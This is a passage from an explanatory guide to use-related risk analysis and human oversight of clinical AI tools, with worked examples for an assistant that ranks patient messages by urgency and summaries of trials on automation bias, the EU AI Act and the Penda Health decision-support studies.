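- share of urgent labels that are correct: 4.75 / 29.5 = 16%

A supplier could describe this assistant as 95% accurate, even though five out of six urgent labels would be wrong. Nurses would soon learn that most messages labelled urgent are not. To make about half of the urgent labels correct, the supplier would have to reduce the share of non-urgent messages labelled urgent to 1%, without missing more of the urgent ones.

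### The use-related risk analysis, column by column

Before filling in the risk table, a maker lists every step of use. The FDA's example for a blood glucose meter has seven tasks: the user inserts a test strip, lances a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the value, interprets it and decides what to do. A list of the device's buttons would leave out interpreting and deciding, which make up most of the work with an AI assistant.

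Makers then look for errors in two directions. In a failure mode and effects analysis, a team starts from each task, asks what could go wrong and follows the consequences forward. In a fault tree analysis, it starts from a harmful outcome and works back to the possible causes. For the clinics, the outcome might be a patient with sepsis whom nobody contacts for two days. This could require the assistant to rank the patient's message too low, the nurses not to open it, and the patient not to call. Working backward makes it easier to notice combinations of events that a team would miss by examining one task at a time.

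*Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) shows the FDA's current format, which has nine columns. The example entries below are for an autoinjector and come from the FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), a draft for drugs and products that combine a drug with a device. The draft puts hazard, harm and severity in one column, so that entry is split here.

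| Column | What the maker enters | Autoinjector |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | A label for tracing the task through other documents | 4 |
| User task | One step of use | Press the green button and hold for ten seconds |
| Possible use error | What the user might do wrongly or leave undone | Holds it for less than ten seconds |
| Hazardous situation | The circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard | The patient receives less than the full dose |
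| Potential harm | The specific effect on the patient or user | Poorer control of symptoms |
| Severity of harm | A level on a scale that the maker supplies | Enough to matter after a single error |
| Critical task | Yes or no | Yes |
| Risk control measures | Design features, warnings or instructions | An instruction to hold until the click |
| Validation method | How the maker will test the control | A simulated injection in the final study |

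The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), the draft of the current guidance, put the hazardous situation and the harm in the same column. Separating them is useful for AI systems because the use environment often enters the analysis as part of the hazardous situation. A nurse who overlooks the same label at ten in the morning and at six on a Friday evening makes the same error, but the patient is in more danger the second time.

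Whether a task is marked as critical in the table depends on the type of product. A medical device's task is critical only if the possible harm is serious, while any possible harm is enough for a product that combines a drug with a device. Using the autoinjector's button is therefore a critical task, because an error could lead to poorer control of symptoms. In the draft's other example, a user fails to pull off the cap, which delays a treatment that isn't urgent. That task is not critical because the expected effect on the patient is insignificant.

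Makers should update the table as they discover new risks. According to humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes*, the final guidance also puts more emphasis on being able to trace each user task through the maker's other documents. An AI operator could likewise label each later test result or complaint with the relevant task number.

### Why severity counts for more than probability

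Although risk depends on both probability and severity, the FDA decides which tasks are critical by the severity of the potential harm alone. In its 2016 guidance, the agency explains that it leaves out probability because the probability of use errors is very difficult to determine, and makers cannot anticipate many of these errors until they have watched people use the device.

Suppose the clinics rated probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. A fatal error they considered very unlikely would score 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a trivial annoyance that happened all the time. If they had underestimated the fatal error's probability by two levels, its score should have been 15. Doctors know fairly well what untreated sepsis does, but nobody knows how often nurses will overlook a label on a screen they have never used. A small test would not settle this, because even if 15 nurses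 each did the task once without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, with 95% confidence.

If the team drops a task from the critical list because the error seems unlikely, it may never test that task, and so never find out that its guess was too low.

Using severity alone can make too many tasks critical, because the definition includes any task that "could" cause serious harm, and in health care almost any delay could conceivably lead to a death. If every row is marked "yes", the column no longer helps anyone set priorities. The clinics can limit this by writing down the chain of events from error to harm and asking a doctor whether it is plausible.

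Judging the severity of each event separately can also hide harm that builds up. In its 2024 draft, the FDA tells makers to consider both one-time and repeated errors, since an error that does little harm once may matter if the user makes it every time.

Probability still helps later, when a team chooses which critical tasks to redesign first and decides whether to accept the residual risk. Once the assistant is running, the clinics will have better information than most device makers, because they can count errors in a sample of logged messages.

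Makers design the final test around a device's critical tasks. Since May 2026, however, a maker whose device has critical tasks can argue that it need not submit new test data to the FDA. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of a single-use lancet with a self-retracting blade. This simple device resembles products that have been on the market for many years. The maker of a new AI assistant that ranks patients by urgency could hardly make the same argument.

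### Rows for the message-ranking assistant

The clinics need a severity scale before they can fill in their table. The IEC's guidance includes an example with five levels, adapted from ISO 14971. The clinics could use these:

1. inconvenience
2. temporary harm that needs no treatment
3. harm that needs treatment
4. permanent or life-threatening harm
5. death

The FDA's 2022 draft defines an injury as serious if it is life-threatening or permanent, or if the patient needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A task is therefore critical if a use error could cause harm at level 4 or 5, and in some cases at level 3.

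| User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm | Severity | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient describes the problem | Leaves out a fever | The assistant ranks an incomplete account, and the message waits | Death from sepsis | 5 | Yes |
| Nurse reads a "routine" label | Takes it as a decision that the patient can wait | An urgent message stays unopened overnight | Death from sepsis | 5 | Yes |
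| Nurse reads the one-line reason | Takes it as a summary of the whole message | Sudden weakness in one arm goes unnoticed | Permanent disability from a stroke | 4 | Yes |
| Nurse checks the rank of a message about a baby | Trusts it, although the specification covers only adults | A baby with meningitis waits | Death | 5 | Yes |
| Nurse reads an "urgent" label | Ignores it after many false ones | A patient with chest pain waits | Death from a heart attack | 5 | Yes |
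| Nurse changes a label | Marks one routine message "urgent" | Other patients wait about two minutes longer | Inconvenience | 1 | No, if it happens once |
| Nurse changes labels all day | Marks most messages "urgent" | The queue no longer separates urgent messages from the rest | Death after a long delay | 5 | Yes |

The last two rows describe the same action, which is critical only when repeated. The first row lists the patient as a user, although no patient will ever see the queue. The clinics will fill in the two remaining columns when they have chosen their safeguards and tests.

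All of these rows concern weekdays. Suppose the clinics then add a weekend service, in which one on-call nurse opens only the urgent and unranked messages and leaves the rest until Monday. Patients send 500 messages a day throughout the week, 1% of them are urgent, and the assistant ranks 5% of the urgent ones too low:

- each day: 500 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.25 messages
- each year: 0.25 × 365 = about 91
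- on the 104 weekend days: 0.25 × 104 = 26

The other 65 arrive on weekdays, when a nurse usually opens them by evening, too late for the clinics' 30-minute target but often in time to help. Six or seven of these will arrive on days with only two nurses and may wait overnight. A message sent early on Saturday may wait two days. The same model ranks the same kind of messages just as accurately at weekends, but its errors are more dangerous then because the messages can wait longer.

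The on-call nurse also did nothing wrong, since she opened every message she was supposed to open. A table that starts from users' errors therefore has no obvious row for what happened. The clinics should still add one, with "none" under use error and "nobody reads the lower queue until Monday" under hazardous situation.

If the nurse manager's original estimate of ten urgent messages a day is right, the number ranked too low doubles to about 183 a year, 52 of them at weekends. The clinics can find out which estimate is closer by having a doctor read a few weeks of old messages before the weekend service begins.

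## Choosing safeguards and judging whether human supervision is one

The column for risk control measures in the clinics' risk table is still empty. ISO 14971 sets the order in which makers should try different kinds of measure. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains that the preferred option is a design in which the hazardous situation cannot occur, such as a single-use device that nobody can use twice. If that is impossible, the maker adds protective measures that make harm less likely or less severe. The last option is information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training.

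The message-ranking assistant could have safeguards of all three kinds:

1. Safe design: the assistant's account has no permission to reply to patients, so it cannot send anyone false reassurance.
2. Protective measure: if nobody opens a message within four hours, the software moves it to just below the urgent ones.
3. Information: a banner reminds nurses that the labels may be wrong.

The missing permission protects patients whatever the nurses do, and the four-hour rule works without anyone having to remember it. The banner helps only when a nurse notices it, believes it and has time to act on it. The heart monitor's label and the camera operators' training both failed this way. The FDA has taken a similar view of chatbots. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency acknowledges that adding "talk to your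 doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive for the patient, and the Chamber, a business federation, agrees.

The clinics can now start to fill in the column:

| Possible use error | Safeguard | Kind | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse takes "routine" as a decision that the patient can wait | Unopened messages move up after four hours | Protective | With two nurses on duty, 140 messages stay unread in any order |
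| Nurse takes the one-line reason as a summary | Remove the reason and show the whole message | Design | She stops reading halfway |
| Nurse trusts the rank of a message about a baby | Messages from children's accounts skip the ranking and go to a nurse | Design | A parent writes from her own account |
| Patient leaves out a fever | The message form asks about fever | Protective | He ticks "no" to finish sooner |

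ISO 14971 also requires makers to check whether a safeguard creates a new hazard. For example, if every patient with a mild cold ticks "fever", the assistant may label many more messages urgent, and the nurses will trust the label less.

The most common safeguard for AI is a person who reviews the output, and where it ranks in this order depends on how the maker sets it up. It is a protective measure if the software holds back a letter until a doctor approves it, but only information if the manual tells doctors to check each letter. Even a required approval shows only that someone clicked a button, not that they checked the letter.

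### What a reviewer needs

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite recent work arguing that, besides being present, a clinician needs the knowledge to judge the AI's output, enough mental capacity to think about it, the authority to decide, and a real opportunity to intervene.

Time is the easiest of these to check. In a Spanish simulation described below, consultations took 10.7% longer with an AI assistant. If reviewing labels slowed the clinics' nurses by the same percentage, 500 messages would take about 18 hours and 27 minutes, more than the 18 hours that three nurses have between them. Other trials found no delay, so the clinics would have to time their own staff.

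A reviewer also needs information that did not come from the system. The two physicists in Panama signed every chart but checked it only against the computer's figures. A nurse who reads the label and the one-line reason likewise has only the system's output to go on until she opens the message. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check.

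Reviewers also need the skill to recognize an error and the authority to correct it. A receptionist cannot tell whether a swollen calf is urgent, and a nurse who can tell may still hesitate to overrule the label if her manager counts every change as a delay. Errors also have to be frequent enough to keep the reviewer looking for them. Someone who has approved 300 correct letters in a row will probably read the next one less closely.

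### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

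Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Half of the cases in the flawed set came with sound advice, so if the planted errors didn't affect scores on those cases, they lowered scores on the other half by about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included such a group. Its 58 doctors had also received AI training, and those with access to a model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Training and access clearly helped these doctors, but the later trial shows that training did not make doctors reliable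 at catching errors.

A run of correct advice may make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Everyone saw the same opening run, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect, but it does show that errors in 30% of the later cases were not frequent enough to keep these readers alert.

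A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake unaided, so agreement alone does not show automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The software generated suggestions every time but displayed them in only some consultations. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the software's influence than 55.8%, although with so few doctors it could be due to chance.

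Overall, the assistance helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the assistant. The unassisted doctors also could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would in a real clinic.

### How the advice reaches the doctor

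In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| What the radiologist saw | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often the radiologist gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
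|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw a list of five possibilities were the most likely to repeat the model's first choice when it was wrong, even though a list looks like the more cautious design.

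Showing the reasoning may have helped less than the table suggests. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, so some radiologists received better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of showing the reasoning disappeared, though this also removed the cases where the format might have mattered most. In a study of 457 clinicians that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, image-based explanations did not significantly protect people from a biased system. A supplier should therefore test an explanation with users before treating it as a safeguard.

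Another option is to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France. Those in the AI group gave their diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise. Their final top three included the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

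This is encouraging, but the 69 appear to be all the answers that started out right, including those followed by a correct suggestion. The number of doctors who had a right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion may have been much smaller. Doctors in the AI group also began with 25.4% of their answers right, compared with 37.2% in the other group. Perhaps some put less effort into a first answer they knew they could change.

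In one cardiology study, doctors had information that the model lacked. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients, including raw scans and heart tracings, but gave the model, Google's AMIE, only the written reports. Specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it.

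The cardiologists reported a probable clinically significant hallucination, meaning an invented or unsupported statement, in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was absent from the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. In another, it concluded that one of two heart measurements must be wrong, but the patient's chart showed treatment between the two tests, so both were right. Several of the researchers work for Google, but the result fits what one would expect based on the conditions for good review.

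### Helping the doctor and checking the model

Most of these trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. That is the right comparison for a hospital that wants to help its doctors. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the model's errors needs to compare the reviewed output with what the model would have produced alone, and two of the trials allow this:

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
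|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In both trials, the model's own answers were better than those reached with doctors involved. On the kidney cases, doctors whose first answer was wrong saw a correct suggestion 178 times, and in 93 of those cases they did not correct their answer. The British members of the public also often saw the right answer and did not use it.

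The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the experiments, but on average they did slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

Hospitals still have reasons to keep the doctor. Written cases contain the relevant facts and usually have one answer, whereas real patients have histories that never reach the model, as the cardiologists found. An average score also gives a fatal error the same weight as a trivial one, and reviewers may be better at catching the fatal ones. But an operator who lists "a doctor reviews the output" as a safeguard should have evidence that the doctor catches more errors than she introduces, at least among the serious ones.

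### How many errors get through?

The number of errors that get past a reviewer is:

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft 10,000 discharge letters a year, and 400 of them (4%) contain a serious error. If doctors catch 70% of the errors, roughly the share of wrong diagnoses that Spitzer's radiologists rejected when they saw the reasoning, 120 get through. If doctors catch only 20%, as radiologists did in the worst case with a list of five, 320 get through.

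The supplier then releases a better model, which makes a serious error in only 2% of drafts. What happens next depends on the doctors:

| Share of errors caught | Errors in drafts | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, old model | 400 | 120 |
| 70%, new model | 200 | 60 |
| 40%, new model | 200 | 120 |
| 20%, new model | 200 | 160 |

If the share caught falls to 40%, the hospital gains nothing from halving the model's errors. There are two reasons to expect some fall. Doctors now meet an error once in 50 letters instead of once in 25, so they have less reason to look. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because a better model is less likely to make obvious ones. None of the trials above measured the same reviewers before and after a model improved, so the size of the fall is a guess, and the hospital should measure the share caught after each update.

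One way to test whether human supervision works is to plant known errors. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. The clinics could add a few wrongly labelled messages from invented patients to the queue and count how many the nurses correct. This also gives the nurses a reason to keep checking. But it takes some of their limited time, and someone has to remove the invented patients before a nurse tries to arrange care for them.

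### Ignored alerts and lost skills

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting correct warnings. *Human Factors Considerations for AI-Enabled Products* (Wiklund and Henry, 2025) lists alert fatigue among the risks makers should analyse, because too many alerts can overwhelm users or lead them to ignore every alert.

A high override rate does not prove that this has happened. In the earlier example, only 16% of the assistant's urgent labels were correct, so a nurse who judged every message correctly would override 84% of those labels. A nurse who overrode 84% at random would have the same override rate but would dismiss most of the real emergencies. The clinics should have a doctor read a sample of the overridden messages and record how many were urgent. If nearly all the overrides were justified, the remedy is to reduce false alerts, and more training for the nurses would be wasted.

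Using AI may also weaken the skill that review depends on. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may stop generating their own diagnoses if they treat a model as an answer engine. The warning rests largely on viewpoint articles and surveys, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on automation bias. Experienced staff losing a skill is also a different problem from new staff never acquiring it, and the second problem would take years to show up in a trial. The clinics don't need to wait for a trial, because each nurse could rank 30 old messages once a month without seeing the labels, and a doctor could check whether her judgement had changed.

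### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and providers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

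- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Articles 14 and 26 together cover most of what a reviewer needs, although neither sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The Pakistani doctors were trained in critical evaluation and free to ignore the model. A provider could give its users the same training and freedom and still have a safeguard that often fails, so the word "effectively" in Article 14 is important.

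These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the oversight obligations for Annex III systems are unchanged.

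*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only gives the EU more time. Standards bodies could still make good use of that time by defining how a provider shows that oversight works. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

### Who should answer for errors?

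In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposed scale of independence, which runs from giving information to directing someone's actions, then acting under supervision, then acting alone. A second scale covers how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

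Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The American Hospital Association had already asked in a letter for evaluation standards for vendors and developers that would apply after deployment (AHA, 2025).

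The experiments support part of this case. A doctor sees one output at a time and may have a minute to judge it, while the maker can test thousands of outputs and change the model. If a doctor's signature shifts the blame to her, the maker also has less reason to prevent errors that she is unlikely to catch.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to consider "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" when judging the consequences of a wrong output. It does not ask the agency to hold doctors liable. But under this proposal, a maker could get a lower risk rating because a doctor reviews the output, without showing that the review works.

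There are good reasons to leave some responsibility with hospitals, which decide how many nurses are on duty and whether staff use a product outside its specification. A supplier can't control either. If developers held all the responsibility, hospitals would have little reason to pay for careful review, and developers might refuse to sell to clinics with difficult patients. Doctors also want a say in how these tools work. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*, the American Medical Association has urged lawmakers to prioritise physician oversight. Such oversight is compatible with making developers responsible, because a doctor can have the power to overrule a system without taking the blame for every error she misses.

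"Developer" can mean either the company that trained the underlying model or the one that built the medical device around it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that under the FDA's proposal, the model's developer could submit a file about the model, but the device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The FDA decides only what a company must show to sell a device, while courts decide who pays when a patient is harmed.

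The clinics can settle part of this in their contract with the supplier. The supplier could be responsible for how often the assistant ranks an urgent message too low, and for any claim that nurses will catch those errors. The supplier would have to state the staffing under which it measured the catch rate, and the clinics would be responsible for providing that staffing. If a manager later cut the team from three nurses to two, the supplier's figure would no longer apply and the clinics would have to measure the catch rate again.

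## Formative evaluation: testing early versions with users

The clinics have chosen some safeguards for the message-ranking assistant, but they have not yet watched a nurse use it. Makers watch people use a product during formative evaluation, while the design can still change. The purpose is to find problems, so a session without mistakes may only mean that the test was too easy. The FDA warns that participants can be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful. It also notes that flaws are cheaper to fix at this stage. If a maker skips formative evaluation and finds flaws in the final test, that test in effect becomes a formative one.

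### Five methods, from cheap to expensive

| Method | What the clinics would do | What it can reveal about the use environment | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Ask an experienced nurse and a usability specialist to criticise the screens | Conditions the experts have met before | Anything that would surprise them |
| Cognitive walkthrough | Guide a nurse through the queue while she explains her thinking | Wrong assumptions about how she works | Errors people make in a hurry or out of habit |
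| Simulated use | Give nurses a prototype and invented messages while a phone rings | The effect of any condition the team reproduces | Conditions nobody thought of, and trust that grows over months |
| Silent running | Rank real messages but hide the labels | Real workloads, delays and missing records | What nurses do when they see a label |
| Limited field trial | Let one clinic use the assistant for a month | How it fits with staffing, habits and other software | Rare errors, and problems at other sites |

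The FDA uses "cognitive walkthrough" for a method in which users take part, but *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) describes it as a way to find problems "without running user studies", with specialists imagining what a user would do. If a supplier reports a walkthrough, the clinics should ask whether any nurses took part.

In simulated use, participants work more independently. The maker's own employees can take part at this stage, although they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it. The team can ask participants to think aloud, which helps explain a pause or a wrong click. The FDA does not accept thinking aloud in the final test because people don't behave that way in real use.

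Silent running, or shadow mode, tests a system on live data without affecting anyone's decisions. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team ran an AI system on chest X-rays without showing radiologists the output, then used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents. Two weeks of silent running would let the clinics measure for themselves how many messages cannot be ranked, instead of relying on the supplier's estimate of 5%. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring delays, missing data and unsupported patients at this stage and leaving overrides and automation bias to later studies in which clinicians see the output. There is no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare, according to a review cited in *Clinical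 AI Beyond Development*.

A field trial can reveal how people use a system once it is no longer new, which an afternoon of simulated use cannot. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in a hospital emergency department. The system fitted in safely, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks.

### How many users?

Suppose a problem affects a share p of users. One user avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent users all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The test therefore reveals the problem with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n:

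- five users, problem affects 31%: 1 − 0.69^5 = 84%
- five users, problem affects 10%: 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%
- fifteen users, problem affects 10%: 1 − 0.9^15 = 79%

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) showed that a model of this kind fitted data from 11 studies. It became the basis for the popular advice to test with five users, which OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, still calls a "somewhat unwritten rule" for medical software. According to MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, five users will find 85% of only those problems that affect at least 31% of users on the tasks in the test, although people often take the advice to mean 85% of all problems.

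The formula also overstates what a test will find if some problems are much harder to notice than others. Suppose five of a product's ten problems affect 60% of users and the other five affect 2%. The average is 31%, but five users will on average find 99% of the common problems and 10% of the rare ones, or about 54% overall.

Users must also be selected independently of one another. Suppose a problem affects 60% of night nurses and no day nurses, and each shift has half the staff. Testing five nurses drawn at random from the whole staff would reveal the problem with probability 83%. If the team picks one shift at random and tests five of its nurses, the probability falls to 49%. Nielsen (2000) recommends testing three or four users from each group when there are two groups, and three from each when there are more. A presentation at the US National Academies gives five to eight users per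 group as typical for formative tests of medical devices.

The value of p depends on the test conditions as well as the product. If the hospital tests its alert tablet in a quiet room with the sound on, the test can't show whether nurses miss alerts when the tablet is muted, however many nurses take part. MeasuringU says the formula doesn't suit open-ended tasks, so it is a poor guide for a chatbot where people can type anything.

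A count of usability problems also doesn't show how serious they are. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* reports that the formula fitted the researchers' own data only for simple problem counts, and that accounting for frequency and severity could have changed the conclusions. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* instead weighs the cost of each extra participant against the expected cost of errors the test would miss. The first estimate of the best sample size for an adrenaline injector, which people need in an emergency, was 100.

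### Ignored warnings in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a clinician's notes whenever the clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months. Use rose from 4% to 47%, but the researchers warn that overconfident clinicians may not ask for advice when they need it.

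*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but found many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of these records, and the physicians found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters.

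At that rate, the discovery formula gives a probability above 99.9% that 100 audited cases would include at least one harmful recommendation, so the small sample can't explain why the audit found none. The two groups of reviewers may have used different standards, or the advice may have changed between the samples. Teams that audit their own product should have outsiders rate some of the same cases.

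Penda rebuilt the tool for January 2025 so that it checked the notes automatically. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell offered advice, and a red pop-up required the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. Testing before and after launch led to several changes:

| What Penda observed | Cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found it awkward to act on advice | It arrived as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the clinician had explained the plan | Check the notes as soon as the clinician leaves a field |
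| Red pop-ups kept returning | Acknowledging one triggered a check of unfinished notes | Stop acknowledgements from triggering a check |
| Too many red alerts about missing history | The threshold did not suit how the clinics take notes | Use a more lenient threshold |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | Nothing showed that a check had found no problem | Add the green tick |
| Advice arrived late during real visits | Many simultaneous requests slowed the system | Rewrite the code, which cut the average reply to under three seconds |

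Penda discovered the delays only by watching clinicians at every clinic after launch. A test with many simultaneous requests might have revealed them before any patient was involved.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and ran it silently for the others. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579, which also matches their account of the exclusions.

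Penda measured whether clinicians acted on warnings by tracking the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of some part of the notes was still red. At first this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the alerts and found that their quality was generally high.

In March, Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues coached them, and each clinician learned how their rate compared with everyone else's. Some had been writing their notes after patients had gone to collect their medicines, so Penda asked them to write during the visit. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

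Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits:

| Reduction in errors compared with clinicians without the tool | First month | 1 March to 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fairly trustworthy, but it does not show why the effect grew. The confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and Penda changed the software, the coaching and the clinicians' working habits at about the same time. The published figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Two physicians rating the same visit had only fair agreement on whether the treatment was wrong (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance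 and 1 is perfect). OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A clinician can clear an alert, and so lower the "left in red" rate, by adding a sentence to the notes without treating the patient any differently. Comparing clinicians by this rate may encourage them to do so.

Two patients died during the study after visits in which AI Consult had produced red alerts. One was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, seen in the first month. Several alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group for which the tool ran silently, so nobody could see its alerts.

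Anyone planning silent running should therefore decide beforehand what to do about hidden warnings. If staff act on all of them, they can no longer see how patients fare without the tool. The clinics could have a separate nurse read only the messages that the assistant labels urgent, and record each time she steps in.

### A later trial with less encouragement

A larger test of patient outcomes began four days after this study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and again randomised the clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but it was also compatible with no benefit (odds ratio 0.77, 95%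 confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

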